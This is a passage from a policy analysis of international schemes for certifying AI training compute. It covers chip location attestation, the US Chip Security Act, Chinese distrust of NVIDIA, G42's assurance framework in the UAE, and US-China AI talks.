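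Some protection has to be in place before a state leaves. Operators could deposit encrypted copies of their evidence abroad, with the decryption key divided between their own government and several others. If the state left, the remaining members could still investigate its old runs. They could also keep accepting honest records from before it left, so developers who had built on models from those runs wouldn't lose their certificates because another country's government decided to leave.

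## Why would governments join, and why would they refuse?

A government will join a certification scheme if it values the evidence it gets more than the evidence and control it gives up. That balance is very different for countries that make AI chips than for countries that have to import them.

### The United States can demand evidence without giving any

The best American argument for joining is that the US has lost track of many chips it tried to control. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalent chips into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Alvarez & Marsal is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, since its team advises on one large chip export and helped design the system behind the UAE scheme described below.) Export law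 can punish the seller, but Washington learns little about how chips are used after delivery. Foreign authorities could certify how they are used and inspect buildings that American officials can't enter.

The US might refuse because other countries would want the same evidence about American data centres. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said the US led China by at least a year and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The US also has less need to bargain than any other country, because the main vendor roots belong to American companies and Congress can put conditions on their exports.

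The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, to detect chips diverted to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

The best-known mechanism is a location check by ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so:

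greatest possible distance ≈ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in mainland China. An operator can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. The check fails if somebody has extracted the chip's key, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

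However, the bill no longer requires a check like this. An August 2025 text required a mechanism that "permits location verification" (House Rules Committee, 2025). By June 2026, the wording was "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (House Rules Committee, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition in the committee's March version, which also allows periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce could therefore comply by sending people to count chips, without any cryptography.

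Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two other useful criticisms. Periodic audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to bring the chips back. The deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year to require the basic mechanisms, two years to study stronger ones, and up to two more to make those compulsory. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

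The Chip Security Act moved quickly in November, as lawmakers questioned how NVIDIA and the Commerce Department had dealt with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include the Act and two other chip bills in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

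The Act would help a certification scheme because a training-run record needs a separate list of the chips at each site, and the committee's version lets Commerce record where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep this list, partly because a future treaty could use it. But the list would cover only exported chips, so it would give other countries no evidence about data centres in the United States.

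### Why would China trust an American root?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips. It also said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

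NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that the owner controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

That line has since become harder to defend. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on each server sends GPU data to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service can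 also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. The tool is still visible software and not a secret circuit, so Reber's denial may have been entirely true. But it is now compulsory for these neoclouds and is meant to support audits by the US government, so a Chinese official could reasonably treat it as a reason to avoid NVIDIA's root.

China has a second reason to refuse, which it is unlikely to state in public. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Each recent NVIDIA chip has its own signing key, so an accurate record of a Chinese training run might contain the identities of thousands of smuggled chips. US investigators could use these identities to trace the sellers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China, or a way to prove that a chip is genuine without revealing which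 chip it is.

Chinese companies are also building their own chips, so the US has less to offer in exchange for evidence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of NVIDIA's H200s while they tried to develop their own hardware (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the companies were "probably many years behind". If he is right, China also has reason to fear that any limit on training would preserve the American lead.

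The best argument for China to join is that it needs to know what American developers are doing. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* says Beijing worries about US companies building powerful cyber tools, denying China access to them, and leaving Chinese networks exposed. Certified records of large American training runs would give it some warning. China would probably want a way to check those records without trusting NVIDIA, such as joint inspections or repeating random segments of the runs on Chinese computers.

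### What the UAE gives and what it gets

The closest arrangement to a bilateral scheme for certifying compute is between the US government and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the US approved the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Even if they were only as fast as the chips in the invented run, 35,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about eight days.

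On 23 February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop an "assurance compute framework" for these chips. Its main parts are:

- **The chips.** G42 will verify where they are and who physically controls them.
- **The users.** It will show continuously who is using the chips and whether they have permission.
- **The work.** It will use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do, down to the level of tokens.

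The chips will run inside what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on staff, buildings and networks that it developed with guidance from both governments.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* goes further and says the system tracks "every 'token' and workload". This sounds like a protected log of what each customer ran, but neither G42 nor the embassy explains whose keys sign the log, what an entry contains or who checks it. A log of tokens could show that an unauthorised customer had used the cluster. To certify a training run, the log would also have to identify the code, the data and the resulting weights. Neither account mentions those.

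The results go to the US. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using the clusters improperly (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He called it a voluntary pilot. The embassy likewise says the system gives "US partners" real-time visibility. The UAE government may see the same information, since it helped design the environment, but none of these accounts mentions this.

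The UAE has received a lot in return, though not evidence. The embassy says that the first NVIDIA chips had arrived by May 2026 and that in July the US moved the UAE into export group A:5, which makes advanced technology easier to obtain. Not all of this can be credited to the framework. The US had approved the chips three months before G42 announced the framework, and the Commerce Department attributed the July decision to the UAE's defence partnership and its support for US security interests. But according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 had been offering strong security to get its licences since at least the previous autumn, when they were still unresolved.

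Under the framework, the US government in effect inspects G42, a foreign company, and rewards it with chips. G42 volunteered for this supervision, but it runs only one way. Bilateral recognition would require a UAE authority to certify G42's records, and the UAE would presumably want American certificates for the American models its citizens use. The public accounts of the framework mention neither.

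G42 hopes other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on technology supply chains, will copy the model. If ten partners did so, each would report to Washington but not to the other partners. Evidence would then flow in only ten of the 110 possible sender-receiver pairs among the 11 countries, including the US.

Alvarez & Marsal claim that such an architecture is "already working" and that the G42 framework has produced leading AI models, including Jais 2. But Jais 2 came out in December 2025, more than two months before G42 announced that it intended to develop the framework, so the claim can apply only to the older environment, which Alvarez & Marsal's own team had helped design. They concede that G42 had advantages other importers will lack, including support from heads of state and individually negotiated licences. No independent test of the token tracking seems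 to be public.

The attraction for other importing states is a faster and more predictable supply of chips. The original *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) says that better security could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners. A state that also wants to regulate foreign AI models would gain even more from a reciprocal scheme, because it would get evidence it could not demand on its own.

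An importer's best reason to refuse is that reporting to the US doesn't guarantee supply. In June 2026 a US directive required an American developer to withdraw two models from all foreign nationals, whether or not they had followed the rules. In November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, and the statement seems to conflict with the huge campus that American companies are building with G42. An importer would be sensible to ask for a written promise before handing over its logs, for example that the US will decide on licences within 60 days and won't withdraw them without evidence.

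### Chip makers and AI developers

NVIDIA's interest in certification has changed with its markets. While it hoped to sell advanced chips in China, any tracking feature could drive away customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account.

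NVIDIA now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so it has less to lose there and more to gain from reassuring Congress. Its tracking tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This weakens the argument that tracking is impossible, though it doesn't show that the tool would stop a determined smuggler. NVIDIA would probably prefer a scheme based on its own service to one that put a public authority above its root of trust. But a shared authority could still help NVIDIA, because foreign buyers might trust a report more if it didn't come from a company under American law.

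AI developers could save a lot of work if every regulator accepted the same record. Better evidence about customers might also protect developers from blunt orders like the June directive. Alvarez & Marsal say that the developer couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The main drawback would be the loss of secrecy. A detailed record could show a competitor how a developer divides its computation between pre-training and reinforcement learning, even if it contained no weights or data. Developers therefore have good reason to support certificates that reveal only a few totals and to oppose more detailed inspections.

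### Have Washington and Beijing discussed verification?

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, and filled in some details at their September summit in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises a White House fact sheet, which used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the fact sheet, the two countries would hold talks on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the talks and the channel, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

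Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

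None of these statements, as reported, mentions verification or attestation. The agreement on military decisions would also be a poor first subject for certificates, because a training-run record can show how a developer trained a model but not whether an officer approved using it in an attack.

The incident channel could be more useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to handle the reports. Those staff would be natural candidates to run a certificate authority later. They would also need a way to confirm that an urgent message came from the other government, so the first keys the two governments exchange for AI may well be for this channel.

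Chips are a more awkward subject. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the US and China discuss chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. This is probably good diplomacy, but attestation starts with the chip, so separating the topics might also keep certification off the agenda.

### Who could start?

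| Pair | What each would gain | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US and UAE | The US gets checked records of the work on exported chips. The UAE gets a steadier supply and, if the scheme became mutual, evidence about American models. | The US already gets much of what it wants without giving evidence back. |
| US and EU | The EU gets checked compute totals for American models. US developers get a report that the EU will accept. | Washington may object to helping a foreign regulator supervise American companies. |
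| China and a buyer of Huawei chips | China makes its chips easier to sell. The buyer gets a supply that doesn't depend on US approval. | Little is public about attestation on Huawei's chips. |
| US and China | Each gets evidence about the other's largest declared runs. | Neither trusts the other's chips, and both fear exposing secrets. |

The US and the UAE could start soonest because G42 has already agreed to much of the monitoring. They could test mutual recognition on a small scale by having a UAE authority certify one training run under American counting rules and a US laboratory certify one under the UAE's. The US and the EU would gain more from certifying training runs, since American developers already have to give the EU compute figures that nobody independently checks. Two friendly importers, such as the UK and Japan, would find it easier to agree politically but would have far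 fewer large runs to certify.

If these arrangements grow, two blocs with separate roots are more likely than a single root. Countries that depend on American chips already have to satisfy Washington, and their operators' evidence is verified against American vendors' roots. China has no reason to put its authorities under a root that the US could influence, and Congress would be equally unwilling to accept one that China could block. Each side could set up its own root without settling these disputes. Access to chips would give importing countries a reason to join one of the blocs, much as trade rules that reward certified countries give them a reason to seek certification.

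Governments may not set up even two shared roots in the next few years. The US can supervise each buyer separately, as it does with G42, so it may see no need for a common authority that would give its partners a vote. China could do the same with Huawei's customers.

Suppose 30 countries split into two blocs of 15, each with its own root. Each root would connect 105 pairs of countries, so the two would cover 210 of the 435 possible pairs, or 48%. The US and China would be among the 225 pairs left unconnected. The two roots could cross-certify each other for a narrow purpose, such as reporting the total computation of very large runs, and use limits on names and policy labels to exclude everything else. The blocs could then compare a few important figures while still using their own chips and inspectors.

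Some importers might prefer to deal with both blocs. In April 2026, Huawei's cloud business expanded its AI service to nine more countries, including Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. These three also buy American chips or belong to Pax Silica. A regulator in one of them could hold both roots as trust anchors and check records from either side. But the bigger powers may not allow this for long. The UAE's ambassador to Washington has already said "We are not hedging" about American technology.
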